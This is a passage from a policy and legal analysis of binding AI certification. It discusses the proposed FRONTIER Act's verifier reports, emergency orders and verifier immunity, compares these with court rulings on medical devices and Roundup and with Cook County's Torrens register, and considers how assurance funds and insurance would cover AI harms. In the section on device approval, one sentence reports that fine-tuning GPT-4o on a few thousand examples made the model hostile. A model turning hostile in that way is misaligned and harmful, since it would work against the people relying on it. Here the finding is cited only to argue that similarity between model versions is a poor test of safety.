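This definition covers many changes that a hash does not detect. Connecting Larch 4 to a laboratory's ordering system does not change the weights but could well count as a substantial modification. The definition is also somewhat circular, because a change counts only if it calls for an assessment, and somebody has to decide whether it does. The under secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria. Each large developer's safety framework would also have to describe how the developer makes the decision, so Larch would usually decide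 first.

The bill is less clear about retraining. Its definition of a frontier model refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", which implies that retraining is a kind of substantial modification, but its formal definition of that term mentions only changes in deployment. If Larch quietly retrained the model and offered it to the same customers with the same features, it could argue that no new report was due. The under secretary's criteria could close that gap by covering any retraining that might alter the results of an earlier risk test.

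The bill was still before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled in Congress that month.

### Withdrawing a finding

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO that a very large developer must hire assesses whether the developer's safety framework, management, monitoring and mitigation keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. It reports at least every six months and does not certify individual models.

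The IVO may conclude between those reports that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid because of new information, unexpected abilities or material changes to a model. It must then send a supplemental report to the under secretary and the developer within seven days. It must do the same if it concludes that its earlier recommendations would no longer be adequate, or that something the developer told the government is no longer accurate.

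The seven days run from the IVO's conclusion, not from the change to the model or the first sign of trouble, so an IVO could take months to reach a conclusion and still report on time. The developer then has seven days to tell the IVO what it will do, and the IVO has another seven to give its opinion of the plan. The developer must send its response and the opinion to the under secretary within 21 days of receiving the report. The government could therefore receive the plan as late as four weeks after the IVO's conclusion, although it would have the warning after one week.

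An assessor may not want to admit that it was wrong. The bill addresses this by requiring the under secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models it verified fail to achieve acceptable mitigation. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, and that the models fell short because the developer did not carry out the remedy. A prompt supplemental report is thus the IVO's best protection. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, such as after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

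A supplemental report does not stop anyone from using the model. If the IVO concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the secretary of commerce, who can issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model.

### Emergency orders and their time limits

The secretary can begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement that the risk is imminent. The order lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide the request within 30 days of receiving it. At the hearing, the secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order.

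The secretary can issue a final order only with a full written finding and while a provisional order is in effect. The final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

Unlike a Torrens title, which continues until somebody changes the register, these orders end unless somebody shows that the danger continues. This suits a product whose developer may repair it within weeks. Legislators could likewise make a finding of safety lapse after a fixed period or a substantial modification unless a certifier renewed it on current evidence. Repeated testing would cost more, and a missed renewal could leave a hospital without a valid finding for a system it uses every day. If the permission continued for a short grace period after the finding lapsed, the hospital would have time to respond.

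Unless it provides otherwise, an order also covers models derived from the named model. A derived model is one made by modifying the named model's weights, including by fine-tuning, compression or merging, or one built after the order takes effect and trained in substantial part on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. Who owns a derived model is a separate dispute.

The table compares how three tests of identity treat changes to Larch 4. It assumes that Larch knows the model's original training compute and has shared the figure.

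| Change to Larch 4 | Does the hash of the weights still match? | Does the change create a new provider under the EU guidelines? | Would an existing emergency order cover the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch connects it to a web browser | Yes | No | Yes |
| Larch retrains it | No | No | Yes |
| A customer fine-tunes it on 6,000 examples | Usually not | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| A rival retrains it with half the original compute | No | Probably | Yes |
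| A rival trains a new model on its answers | No | The rival is the provider of its own model | Only if the rival built it after the order and relied substantially on the answers |

Tracing descendants by ancestry suits an emergency because officials can act without testing every variant. It also risks stopping harmless variants, since a compressed copy that has lost the dangerous ability would fall under the order until the secretary exempted it. Ancestry can also be hard to prove. A hash does not reveal it, so officials would need training records, or a telling similarity between two models' answers, to show that a rival had trained on Larch 4.

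Even when an order covers a model, it may not bind the person running it. The order binds the developer that receives it, the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. If Larch had published the weights of Larch 4 before the order, it appears that a stranger with a copy on a private server would not be bound. The secretary could issue a separate order to a stranger who qualified as a frontier developer, but most people who download a model would not qualify.

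## What courts still decide when a product is registered or approved

If the argument for a binding entry is right, courts should have less to decide once an official has settled a question. We can test this with American rules on medical devices and pesticides, because officials examine some of these products closely and others hardly at all, and people have sued over both kinds. We can also test it with land in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, because landowners there could choose between a Torrens register and the ordinary recording of deeds for almost a century.

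Most product injury lawsuits rest on state law. Congress can limit them through preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. The federal statutes on medical devices and pesticides both forbid states to add to or depart from certain federal requirements. A jury's verdict can count as a state requirement because it holds the manufacturer to a legal duty. A manufacturer can therefore defeat a claim by showing that a federal agency has already decided the point, but not every registration involves such a decision.

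### Registered device makers

Medical device makers register their establishments with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under a federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to establishment registration or to registration number* (2025), registration "does not in any way denote approval" of the establishment or its products. Registration gives a court hearing an injury claim no official finding about the device, so the patient can dispute every point.

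The rule also treats any suggestion that registration means official approval as misbranding, an offence that covers false or misleading labelling. The law firm Goodwin (2022) describes FDA warning letters to companies that displayed registration certificates made to look like government documents. Some certificates carried a disclaimer that they did not denote approval, but the FDA still found them misleading because readers could easily overlook it.

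The FRONTIER Act's list of developers is the closest AI equivalent because it would identify companies without examining their models. The FDA's experience suggests that a notice on the official list would do little good if developers could print impressive certificates of their own. A rule against implying approval would address such advertising directly.

### Cleared devices and approved devices

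Congress gave the FDA broad power over new medical devices in 1976, after the failure of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that about 2.2 million American women had used. By early 1976, more than 500 lawsuits over the device together sought more than $400 million, according to Justice Ginsburg's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008).

The riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, ordinarily need premarket approval. The manufacturer submits its safety studies, a full description of the design and manufacturing methods, and a proposed label. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application and approves the device only if it finds reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

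Most new devices in this class avoid that examination. Devices already on sale in 1976 could stay on the market until the FDA required approval for them, and a new device can also be sold without approval if the agency finds it "substantially equivalent" to an exempt one. Lawyers call this route 510(k) clearance, after a section of the statute. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32.

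The FDA may therefore clear a device on the basis of an older one that it never examined for safety. Torrens made a similar complaint about derivative land titles.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let patients sue over an FDA-cleared device for negligence and under strict liability, which can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product even if it took care. The court later summarised its reasons in *Riegel*. The general federal rules on manufacturing and labelling applied to almost every device and were not specific to this one. Clearance was specific to the device, but the FDA had assessed only whether it was equivalent to an older one. The agency had not formally reviewed the device's safety or required it to take any particular form.

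*Riegel* involved a balloon catheter that received premarket approval in 1994. Two years later, a doctor used it to widen Charles Riegel's coronary artery, although the label advised against using it in arteries like his. The doctor inflated the balloon to 10 atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight, and it burst. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law over the catheter's design, labelling and manufacture.

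The court rejected their claims. It first held that approval had imposed requirements on this particular catheter. The FDA had found reasonable assurance that the catheter was safe if made to the approved specifications, and Medtronic had to follow these almost exactly. The court then held that New York's general duties of care would add to the federal requirements. If a jury decided that the catheter needed a safer design, New York law would require a different product from the one the FDA had approved.

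The depth of the examination mattered in both steps. Without a full review, the FDA would have had no safety finding for a jury to contradict and no reason to hold Medtronic to one design. Clearance allows a device onto the market without settling either matter, so a verdict against the manufacturer does not undo any FDA decision.

After a device receives premarket approval, a patient can still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the federal rules, for example by using a weaker balloon than the FDA approved. Lawyers call this a parallel claim, because the state duty matches the federal one. The Riegels argued in the Supreme Court that theirs was such a claim, but they raised the point too late. The decision also concerned only the manufacturer, so it did not settle whether the doctor should pay for inflating the balloon too far.

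Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, defended the result partly on policy grounds, arguing that a jury sees the patient a device has injured but not the patients it has helped, while the FDA has to weigh both. The agency had approved a heart device for children even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived, because the alternatives were so poor. Justice Ginsburg answered that Congress had created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough regulation may miss a product's potential problems.

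Both arguments have force. Juries may well undervalue the patients who benefit, but the FDA completes its 1,200 hours of review before most of the evidence from ordinary use exists. Justice Stevens agreed with Ginsburg about the statute's history and purpose, but voted with the majority because he thought its words barred these claims. His vote is a reason to be careful with *Riegel* as a precedent for AI, because the court was interpreting a particular statute. Legislators who write a new one can let injured people sue over an approved product.

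A thorough examination does not bar lawsuits by itself. New drugs also need FDA approval, but the clause the court applied in *Riegel* covers only devices, and the justices disagreed about what followed for drugs. An AI law that required extensive tests but did not mention lawsuits would leave courts similarly uncertain.

The protection in *Riegel* also depends on the product staying the same. A manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change to an approved device that would affect its safety or effectiveness, and the agency judges the change by largely the same criteria as the original application. A developer that retrains its model every few weeks could hardly operate under that rule. It might prefer something like 510(k) clearance, in which a certifier checks only whether the new version resembles the old one. But under the reasoning in *Lohr*, such a limited review would not justify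 barring a lawsuit. Resemblance is also a poor guide to safety, because fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can make a model hostile, as it did in the experiment with GPT-4o.

### Roundup and its approved label

In June 2026 the Supreme Court extended the reasoning of *Riegel* to pesticides, in a case about Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup. Before registering a pesticide, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews the product's formula, its possible harmful effects, the manufacturer's tests and the proposed label. The agency must find that the product will not generally cause unreasonable harm to people or the environment, and that the label carries every necessary warning.

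Section 136a(f)(2) of title 7 of the United States Code makes registration prima facie evidence that a pesticide and its label comply with the registration rules. This evidence is enough unless somebody rebuts it. The same provision bars registration as a defence to an offence under the pesticide statute, so the EPA can register a product and later penalise the manufacturer for selling it.

Justice Jackson's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) gives an example from 1999, when the EPA approved a label for a Roundup product that did not warn users about leaks. The agency soon found that the product could leak or spray onto people who followed the directions, and it fined Monsanto for misbranding.

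John Durnell had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a type of blood cancer. He sued Monsanto in Missouri in 2019, arguing that the label should have warned him about cancer, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million. The EPA had repeatedly concluded that glyphosate, the active ingredient, was not likely to cause cancer, and did not require a warning. The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that federal law barred Durnell's claim.

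Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion rests on the link between registration and the label. Once the EPA had approved the label, Monsanto had to use it until the agency approved or required a change, and could face penalties if it did not. Durnell's claim would have required a different label, so Missouri law would have added to the federal requirements, which the statute forbids. Kavanaugh thought *Riegel* settled the matter, since the FDA also approves a device's label and then requires the manufacturer to use it. The court held only that Missouri could not require a cancer warning, and did not decide whether Roundup causes cancer.

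Durnell argued that registration should be no defence against an injured user because it was no defence against the EPA. The majority replied that section 136a(f)(2) deals with offences under the federal statute and does not apply to state lawsuits. It added that Monsanto was relying on the EPA's specific decision about cancer warnings, not on the mere fact of registration.

The majority also pointed to the history of the provision. Under the original 1947 statute, the government could not refuse to register a pesticide, so registration did not show that the product complied with the law. Congress turned registration into a real examination in 1972, but a version of the old rule survived. If legislators open an AI register as a simple record and add tests later, they will also need to revise the rule on what an entry proves, or courts will have to work out how the old rule fits the new system.

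Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, argued that the claim added nothing to federal law. The statute already forbids the sale of a pesticide without the necessary warnings, and a label can lack those warnings even after the EPA has approved it. In her view, a state could let people sue for a breach of the same duty. She also argued that Monsanto could have applied to change its label, and that on at least six occasions the EPA had let manufacturers add cancer warnings for particular states without prior approval.

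The majority read the regulations differently but said the point made no difference. Even if Monsanto had been free to add a warning, the EPA had not required one, so Missouri could not do so either. This reasoning weakens another of the majority's arguments, that it would be unfair to punish a company for obeying the government, because a company that omits an optional warning is not following an order. But it does give lower courts the simple rule that a jury cannot require a safety warning if the EPA has considered it and decided against requiring it.

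The EPA's judgement now restricts injured users more than it restricts the EPA. The agency can revise its judgement at any time and must review each registration every 15 years. Anyone may petition it to modify or cancel a registration, and courts can review its answer. In 2022 a federal appeals court vacated the EPA's 2020 interim decision on glyphosate. Courts still hear challenges to how the agency reached its conclusions, but a successful challenge does not compensate someone who is already ill.

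### Lawsuits after *Durnell*

The *Durnell* ruling concerns what a pesticide's label must say about safety. A state can still ban the product, and people may also be able to sue over a label's claims that a product works. In *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), the Supreme Court refused to rule out claims by farmers who said a pesticide had stunted their crops. The *Durnell* majority distinguished *Bates* on the ground that the EPA had not reviewed whether the pesticide was effective. Justice Jackson thought *Bates* rested on other reasons, but under either reading the farmers' claims did not contradict an official finding.

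People who blame Roundup for their cancer can still make other arguments. Darin Luneckas, a lawyer in Iowa quoted in Michigan Public's *Bayer won its Roundup case* (2026), said that plaintiffs had lost their easiest claim. They might now have to argue that the product's design was defective or that the company failed to test it properly, which would require different experts and cost more. According to the German broadcaster DW, many of the remaining lawsuits already allege negligence, misleading marketing or a defective product. DW expects Bayer, Monsanto's parent company, to argue that the ruling weakens these claims too.

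Courts have begun to deal with those disputes. Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell* reports that the Supreme Court sent back a California man's $28 million verdict. Law360's *Roundup User Says Justices' Ruling Doesn't Bar His Claims* reports that another Roundup user, in Massachusetts, has told a federal judge that *Durnell* does not defeat his suit.

The Supreme Court also left open Monsanto's other preemption argument, that the company could not comply with both state and federal law. Justice Thomas joined the majority but wrote separately to question whether an agency's decisions, as opposed to laws passed by Congress, can displace state law. If the court adopted the view that they cannot, an AI regulator's finding could lose much of its power to stop lawsuits unless Congress had written the protection into the statute.

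Few Roundup claims have reached a jury verdict. In February, before the ruling, Fortune (2026) put the number of claims at about 200,000. Juries had decided 24 cases, 13 for Bayer and 11 for the plaintiffs. Bayer had proposed a $7.25 billion settlement to resolve most of the remaining lawsuits and future claims. A short item published alongside AgWeb's *Bayer Proposes Class Settlement Deal in Monsanto's Roundup Litigation* refers to the settlement's final approval after the ruling. For most claimants, then, a rule like the one in *Durnell* in practice affects whether they get a settlement and how much it pays.

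Establishing that the EPA's decision barred the claim also took a great deal of litigation. Lower courts had disagreed, and the Supreme Court ruled seven years after Durnell sued. Congress could avoid some of this for AI by listing the claims that an approval bars. If a federal regulator approved the warnings for a hospital's drug-dosing system and prohibited the developer from changing them, a statute worded like the pesticide law would prevent a patient who received an overdose from arguing that the system needed a stronger warning. The patient might still argue that the developer had designed the system badly, but without a clear list the parties could spend years finding out whether that argument was allowed.

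### Cook County's two land systems

A fire destroyed Cook County's property records in 1871, which made it hard to verify who owned land in a growing city. The state legislature provided for a Torrens register in 1897, according to the Encyclopedia of Chicago's *Torrens Title*. The county also continued to record deeds.

In Cook County, an owner who wanted to register land for the first time had to begin a court case to determine who owned it, even if nobody would ever have disputed the ownership. In return, later buyers did not have to trace old deeds. A binding AI register would involve a similar tradeoff if it required developers to go through a contested hearing before certification. The hearing might prevent later disputes, but it would also be required for models that never hurt anyone.

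Economists have used the county to study whether the Torrens system makes land more valuable. *Title Systems and Land Values* (Miceli, Munneke and colleagues, 2002) models how the risk of a rival claim and transaction costs affect land prices under each system. It predicts that land will be worth more under Torrens, other things being equal, because a rival claimant cannot take it from the current owner.

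Suppose a plot is worth $200,000 and there is a 2% chance that someone with a better claim will appear. Under recording, a buyer without insurance faces an expected loss of $4,000 and might pay up to that much extra for a registered title. If the chance is only 0.1%, the expected loss is $200. Registration that costs $1,000 would be worthwhile at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

A simple comparison of land prices in Cook County could be misleading because owners chose which system to use. For example, owners of expensive land had more to lose and may have been more likely to register it. Registered land would then sell for more even if registration added nothing to its value. Miceli and colleagues therefore argued that studies must separate the effect of the system from the effect of owners' choice, and they used the county's two systems to examine this.

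Miceli, Munneke and colleagues (2008) returned to the county to study commercial and industrial property. Owners tended to choose between the systems as the theory predicted, and registration raised the value of land once the analysis controlled for that choice. The result supports the view that people who rely on a binding entry value it. It is weaker evidence about litigation, because a higher price could reflect lower transaction costs or greater confidence as well as fewer lawsuits.

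Few owners chose to join the register in its later years. The Encyclopedia of Chicago counts 163 new registrations between 1967 and 1977, or about 15 a year. The register was slow, and private title insurers competed with it. Investors who bought mortgages from the original lenders also refused to accept Torrens certificates. A lender that planned to sell its mortgages therefore had reason to avoid registered land, however secure the owner's title was in court. The legislature acted to end the system in January 1992.

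A binding AI register could have the same problem. If a hospital's insurer refused to cover a certified model without tests of its own, the hospital would save little by relying on the certificate. Legislators can require courts to accept an entry, but insurers, lenders and customers may still ask for other evidence.

Ending the register did not reopen old disputes. The Illinois Compiled Statutes keep earlier rulings on title in force for the period when the land was registered, and preserve rights to claim damages from the county. If an AI register closed, it would need a similar rule to protect hospitals that had relied on its entries.

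### The regimes compared

*Lohr*, *Riegel* and *Durnell* support a limited version of the claim that stronger registration reduces litigation. Where an agency has examined a point and Congress has barred states from adding to its decision, a court can dismiss a claim that would require more than the agency did. Plaintiffs then look for a point the agency did not examine, or for evidence that the manufacturer broke the federal rules. The cases show which claims survive, but not how many people sue. The number of Roundup claims, for instance, also reflects how many people used the product and how actively lawyers sought clients.

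Catheters and pesticides are more uniform than AI systems. Two catheters of the same model are nearly identical, and a manufacturer may not sell a pesticide whose composition differs from the one it registered. A chatbot can give two users different answers on the same day, and its developer may change it the next week. An approval that covers everything a catheter is supposed to do is also easier to write than one that covers everything a general AI model might do.

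The harms differ too. Money can replace much of what a landowner loses through a bad entry, but it cannot restore the health of a patient with kidney damage or cancer. In a cancer case, the parties may also argue for years about what caused the illness. An AI system might injure one identifiable patient, or it might help someone attack more people than any company could compensate. A rule that works tolerably for burst catheters could work badly for harm on that scale.

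Preemption works because American federal law can override state law. A state that set up its own AI register, or a country without separate state and federal law, would have to limit lawsuits directly, as Ohio's bill would. The Cook County evidence concerns property, not injuries, so it cannot show how juries would treat a certified model.

| Entry | What the authority examines | Legal effect | What courts still hear |
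|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of a device maker | No device | None on whether a device is safe | The whole injury claim |
| 510(k) clearance of a device | Whether the device is equivalent to an exempt one | The manufacturer may sell it | Negligence and strict liability claims, as in *Lohr* |
| Premarket approval of a device | Safety, effectiveness, design, manufacturing and label | The manufacturer may sell it, and states may not demand more | Claims that the manufacturer broke federal rules |
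| Registration of a pesticide | Risks to health and the environment, and the label | The manufacturer may sell it; registration is initial evidence of compliance, and states may not require further safety warnings | EPA enforcement, challenges to EPA decisions and some claims about effectiveness; the scope for claims about design or testing is unsettled |
| Torrens title in Cook County | Who owns the land, through a court case | The registered person owns the land, subject to exceptions | Disputes over the exceptions, and claims for damages against the county |
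| Recorded deed in Cook County | Not whether the deed is valid | Later buyers have notice of the deed | Who owns the land |

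## Who pays when the register is wrong

Under a Torrens system, a landowner can lose her land through a forgery because the law lets buyers rely on the register. She should not have to bear the whole loss from a rule that benefits them, so an assurance fund spreads it among the people who use the register. In New South Wales, according to Coutts Legal's *The Abolishment of the Torrens Assurance Levy* (2012), A$4 of each dealing's lodging fee was to go into the fund from July 2011.

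A certificate that bars lawsuits creates the same problem. Suppose the certifier's test was faulty in the case of the patient who received ten times the correct dose. That patient had probably never heard of the register. If the certificate defeats any claim against the developer and the hospital, as it would have under the first version of SB 813, they gain certainty, but the patient, a health insurer or the taxpayer must pay to treat the kidney damage.

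Certified developers could pay into a fund for such patients. Whether that would work depends mainly on how often the register is wrong and how much each mistake costs.

### What land registers pay out

For land, compensation can cost very little. England and Wales has no Torrens statute, but registration there also confers title, and the state compensates people who lose through mistakes in the register. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that the registry paid four claims for fraud and forgery in 2024–25, when it received more than 4.4 million applications and identified 86 as fraudulent. The four payments totalled £398,964, according to Today's Conveyancer. That is about 1.5 pence for each of the more than 27 million titles on the register (HM Land Registry, 2026).

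The figure covers only fraud and forgery, so it leaves out compensation for the registry's own errors. Some of the money may relate to applications from earlier years, because fraud can take time to discover. Even so, the total is tiny compared with the value of land and property in England and Wales, which is nearly £9 trillion.

Funds keep their costs down partly by refusing claims. The Office of the Registrar General's *Claim for Compensation from the Torrens Assurance Fund* explains that in New South Wales a person can claim only for a loss suffered within the past six years. The registrar general may refuse to pay if the claimant's conduct caused the loss, or if a solicitor or conveyancer caused it through fraud or negligence. An AI fund with a similar rule might refuse to pay for a loss caused by a hospital's negligence. A patient could then wait for compensation while the fund and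 the hospital argued over who had caused the overdose.

In New South Wales, a private operator has run the register since 2017 under a 35-year concession, but the minister still oversees the assurance fund that covers the register's mistakes, according to the Office of the Registrar General's *Regulatory Charter*. A government that relied on private certifiers for AI could likewise keep responsibility for compensation.

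Section 134 of New South Wales's *Real Property Act 1900* (1900), reproduced by AustLII, lets the fund receive advances from the Treasurer and money voted by Parliament as well as fees. California's Torrens fund had no such support, and a single large judgment in *Gill v. Johnson* (1937) exhausted it. California later abolished its Torrens system.

### Immunity for the verifier

Under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that would require very large developers to retain a licensed IVO, the IVO would not normally have to pay damages if its assessment was mistaken and a catastrophe followed. Section 5(q) makes the IVO immune under federal and state law from all claims for loss that results when a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed materialises. The IVO only needs to have held a licence at the time of the assessment, so it keeps the immunity even if the under secretary revokes the licence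 after the disaster.

The only exception is a federal lawsuit over death or serious physical injury that the IVO caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct occurred and that it caused the harm. A business that lost its factory but had no injured staff could not use the exception.

The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act, a 2005 law that protects companies supplying vaccines and drugs in a public health emergency. A defendant must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without justification, and in disregard of an obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh benefit. The Act describes this standard as stricter than recklessness. An IVO that skipped half its tests to save money might well not meet it.

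Two procedural rules narrow the exception further. As a matter of law, an IVO has not committed wilful misconduct if it followed its duties under the section and all applicable regulations, guidelines and recommendations. The plaintiff also cannot obtain the IVO's internal documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss. The plaintiff would therefore have to describe the misconduct convincingly from public information, which would include the assessment report only in redacted form.

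The immunity applies only to catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks of a single incident that, in one of several listed ways, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The immunity would not cover one patient's overdose. Oddly, an IVO could face a lawsuit over a small accident and be immune after a large one. If an incident seriously injured about 50 people, the IVO would have a reason to argue that the number was above 50.

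The immunity has a practical defence. An IVO might have only a few dozen staff. One claim for $1 billion would bankrupt it, and no sensible person would run such a business without immunity or a lot of insurance. Victims would recover only a small part of their losses from a bankrupt IVO, so immunity may cost them little money, though it removes a reason for the IVO to be careful.

Licensing is supposed to supply that reason instead. Fathom welcomed the bill with a statement from Andrew Freedman calling for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes", and pointed to the government's power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails. Revocation is a serious threat because it would end an IVO's business, but it would not compensate anyone who was hurt. Neither Fathom's statement nor the bill summary from Rep. Trahan's office mentions the immunity.

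An assurance fund also relieves the registrar of most personal risk, but the injured person can claim from the fund instead. The PREP Act similarly paired immunity with a compensation fund, although that fund has paid very few of the thousands of claims over Covid-19 vaccines and treatments. The FRONTIER Act adopts the PREP Act's definition of misconduct but creates no equivalent fund.

The bill as introduced does not shield developers in the same way. Section 5(q) protects only IVOs, and no other section makes a favourable assessment a defence to an injury claim. Section 9 stops states from imposing new obligations on developers over risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting, but it preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Ordinary negligence law fits that description, so people injured in a catastrophe could still sue the developer.

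Injured people who sue the developer might not win, or might not be able to collect the money if they did. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* explains that under current law a developer is liable only if it failed to take well-established precautions that the plaintiff can prove would have prevented the harm. There may be no well-established precautions against a new kind of AI failure. The bill also does not require developers to carry insurance. To count as a very large developer, a company must have taken in more than $5 billion over three years, but it must also have spent at least $10 billion on AI, so it may have little money left when the claims arrive.

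### A million titles and ten AI systems

An assurance fund that works for land could fail to fill the gap for frontier AI, as the invented figures below illustrate.

Suppose a land register holds a million titles and makes 100 compensable errors a year at $300,000 each. The errors cost $30 million a year, or $30 per title. Now suppose an AI register lists ten certified systems, each with a 0.1% chance per year of causing a $1 billion loss. The average loss is $1 million per system per year, so each developer pays that amount into the fund, which receives $10 million a year.

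Both funds charge enough to cover their average losses. But the AI fund would need 100 years of contributions, ignoring interest, to save the $1 billion needed to pay for a single loss. The chance that at least one of the ten systems causes a loss in the first ten years is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, and the fund could have saved no more than $100 million by then. Over the full 100 years, the chance of at least one loss is about 63%.

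The land fund can budget because it has many small claims. If errors occur independently, it will have about 80 to 120 claims in most years and pay out $24 million to $36 million. A modest reserve covers the bad years. The AI fund will usually pay nothing, but when it does have a claim, it will owe 100 times its annual income. To make its yearly payouts as steady as the land fund's, it would need about 100,000 systems with the same risk, and there are far fewer frontier models than that.

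Errors in a land register are also mostly unrelated. A forged signature in one town does not make a forgery in another more likely. But AI systems may share a fault because their developers used similar training methods, or because the certifier gave all ten the same defective test. The last column of the table shows the extreme case, in which either all ten systems fail or none does.

| | Land register | Ten AI systems with separate faults | Ten AI systems with one shared fault |
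|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost per year | $30 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Yearly contribution | $30 per title | $1 million per system | $1 million per system |
| Cost of one event | $300,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Contributions needed to pay for one event | About four days | 100 years | 1,000 years |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | Practically certain | 9.5% | 1% |

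A shared fault makes a loss less likely but ten times as large, so the average cost stays the same. A fund that set contributions by average cost alone would charge the same amount.

The fund's managers would also struggle to find out whether the 0.1% estimate was right. Land registers can set their fees from long experience. The Government of Ontario's *Land titles assurance fund annual payments* (2026), for instance, lists what the province's fund has paid each year since 1993. The managers would learn much less from ten years without an AI catastrophe. If the true risk were 1% per system, and each developer should have been paying $10 million, there would still be a 37% chance of no catastrophe in that time.

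### Compensation for vaccine injuries

The United States has combined protection from lawsuits with compensation before. In the 1980s, lawsuits over childhood vaccines drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, where people must seek compensation before they can sue the manufacturer.

A vaccine injury claim goes to the US Court of Federal Claims, with the government as the defendant. The claimant does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which each must appear, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours. If the injury fits the table, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government shows another cause. Claimants with other injuries must prove that the vaccine caused them. The programme covers medical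 costs and lost earnings, but it limits payments for pain and suffering to $250,000.

Someone who rejects the programme's decision can still sue the manufacturer, but only on limited grounds. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the 1986 law bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents per disease prevented, funds the awards, which have totalled more than $5 billion since 1988. The tax works because Americans receive a very large number of doses and the injuries are rare, separate and individually affordable to compensate. The programme resembles a land register in this respect.

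A similar levy might suit everyday injuries from certified AI systems. Suppose, again with invented figures, that hospitals use a dosing system ten million times a year, and it causes 20 serious injuries that cost $500,000 each. A charge of $1 per use would cover them. The system's records would show which dose it recommended, so a table of injuries could cover obvious overdoses. Subtler mistakes would be harder to list. A system that slightly favoured the wrong treatment might harm many patients without leaving clear evidence in any one case.

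### Nuclear accidents

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals with the kind of loss that would empty the ten-system fund. A serious reactor accident could cost far more than the reactor's operator is worth. As Reddy explains, once potential damages exceed what a company could pay, spending more on safety no longer reduces its expected costs, because the accident would bankrupt it either way.

The Price-Anderson Act requires US nuclear operators to buy the maximum private insurance available, which in 2024 was $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes after the event, up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, before a surcharge. The two layers together provided roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at about that amount, and Congress has promised to consider what further compensation is necessary if damages exceed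 it. For the most serious accidents, operators also give up certain legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

Because most of the money is collected after an accident, nobody has to spend a century building up a fund first. In the invented example, each of the ten AI developers could promise to pay up to $100 million after a disaster, which would cover one $1 billion loss. But the developer responsible might already be insolvent, and a shared fault could leave all ten facing claims at once. The nuclear industry spreads contributions over more than 90 reactors, which also gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at the others.

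American operators have never had to pay into the second layer. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, private insurance covered the claims and legal costs of about $71 million. The scheme has worked for one moderate loss, but nobody knows how smoothly it would raise $16 billion.

A third American law uses compulsory insurance to set the limit on damages. Under the SAFETY Act, the Department of Homeland Security can designate a product as an anti-terrorism technology. Finch (2015) told Congress that the department and the company then agree on how much insurance the company must carry, and damages cannot exceed that amount. Once claimants have used up the insurance, they can recover nothing more that year. The insurance requirement guarantees them some money, unlike the first version of SB 813, but the people injured in a very large attack would have to share a fixed sum.

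### Insurance for AI developers

Some proposals would use insurance to improve safety as well as to compensate victims. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would require developers to buy liability insurance instead of choosing and paying their own IVOs. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay the claims, so it has a financial reason to assess that risk accurately. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that makes the same mistake about a catastrophic risk could lose its licence but would not pay damages.

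An insurer may also care about harm that its customer would ignore. LawAI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours. The owner has no financial reason to count that benefit, but a company that insures most of the street does. Similarly, a company that insured several AI developers would gain if one of them shared with the rest a method of preventing cyberattacks.

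Global insurers can also cover AI risk alongside hurricane and earthquake risk. The industry could manage a $1 billion claim, since it has recently paid more than $100 billion a year for natural disasters. That solves much of the problem in the ten-system example, though not if the loss is 100 times larger. An insurer's incentive to be careful also stops at the policy limit. If a developer buys $1 billion of cover, the insurer loses the same amount whether the disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion.

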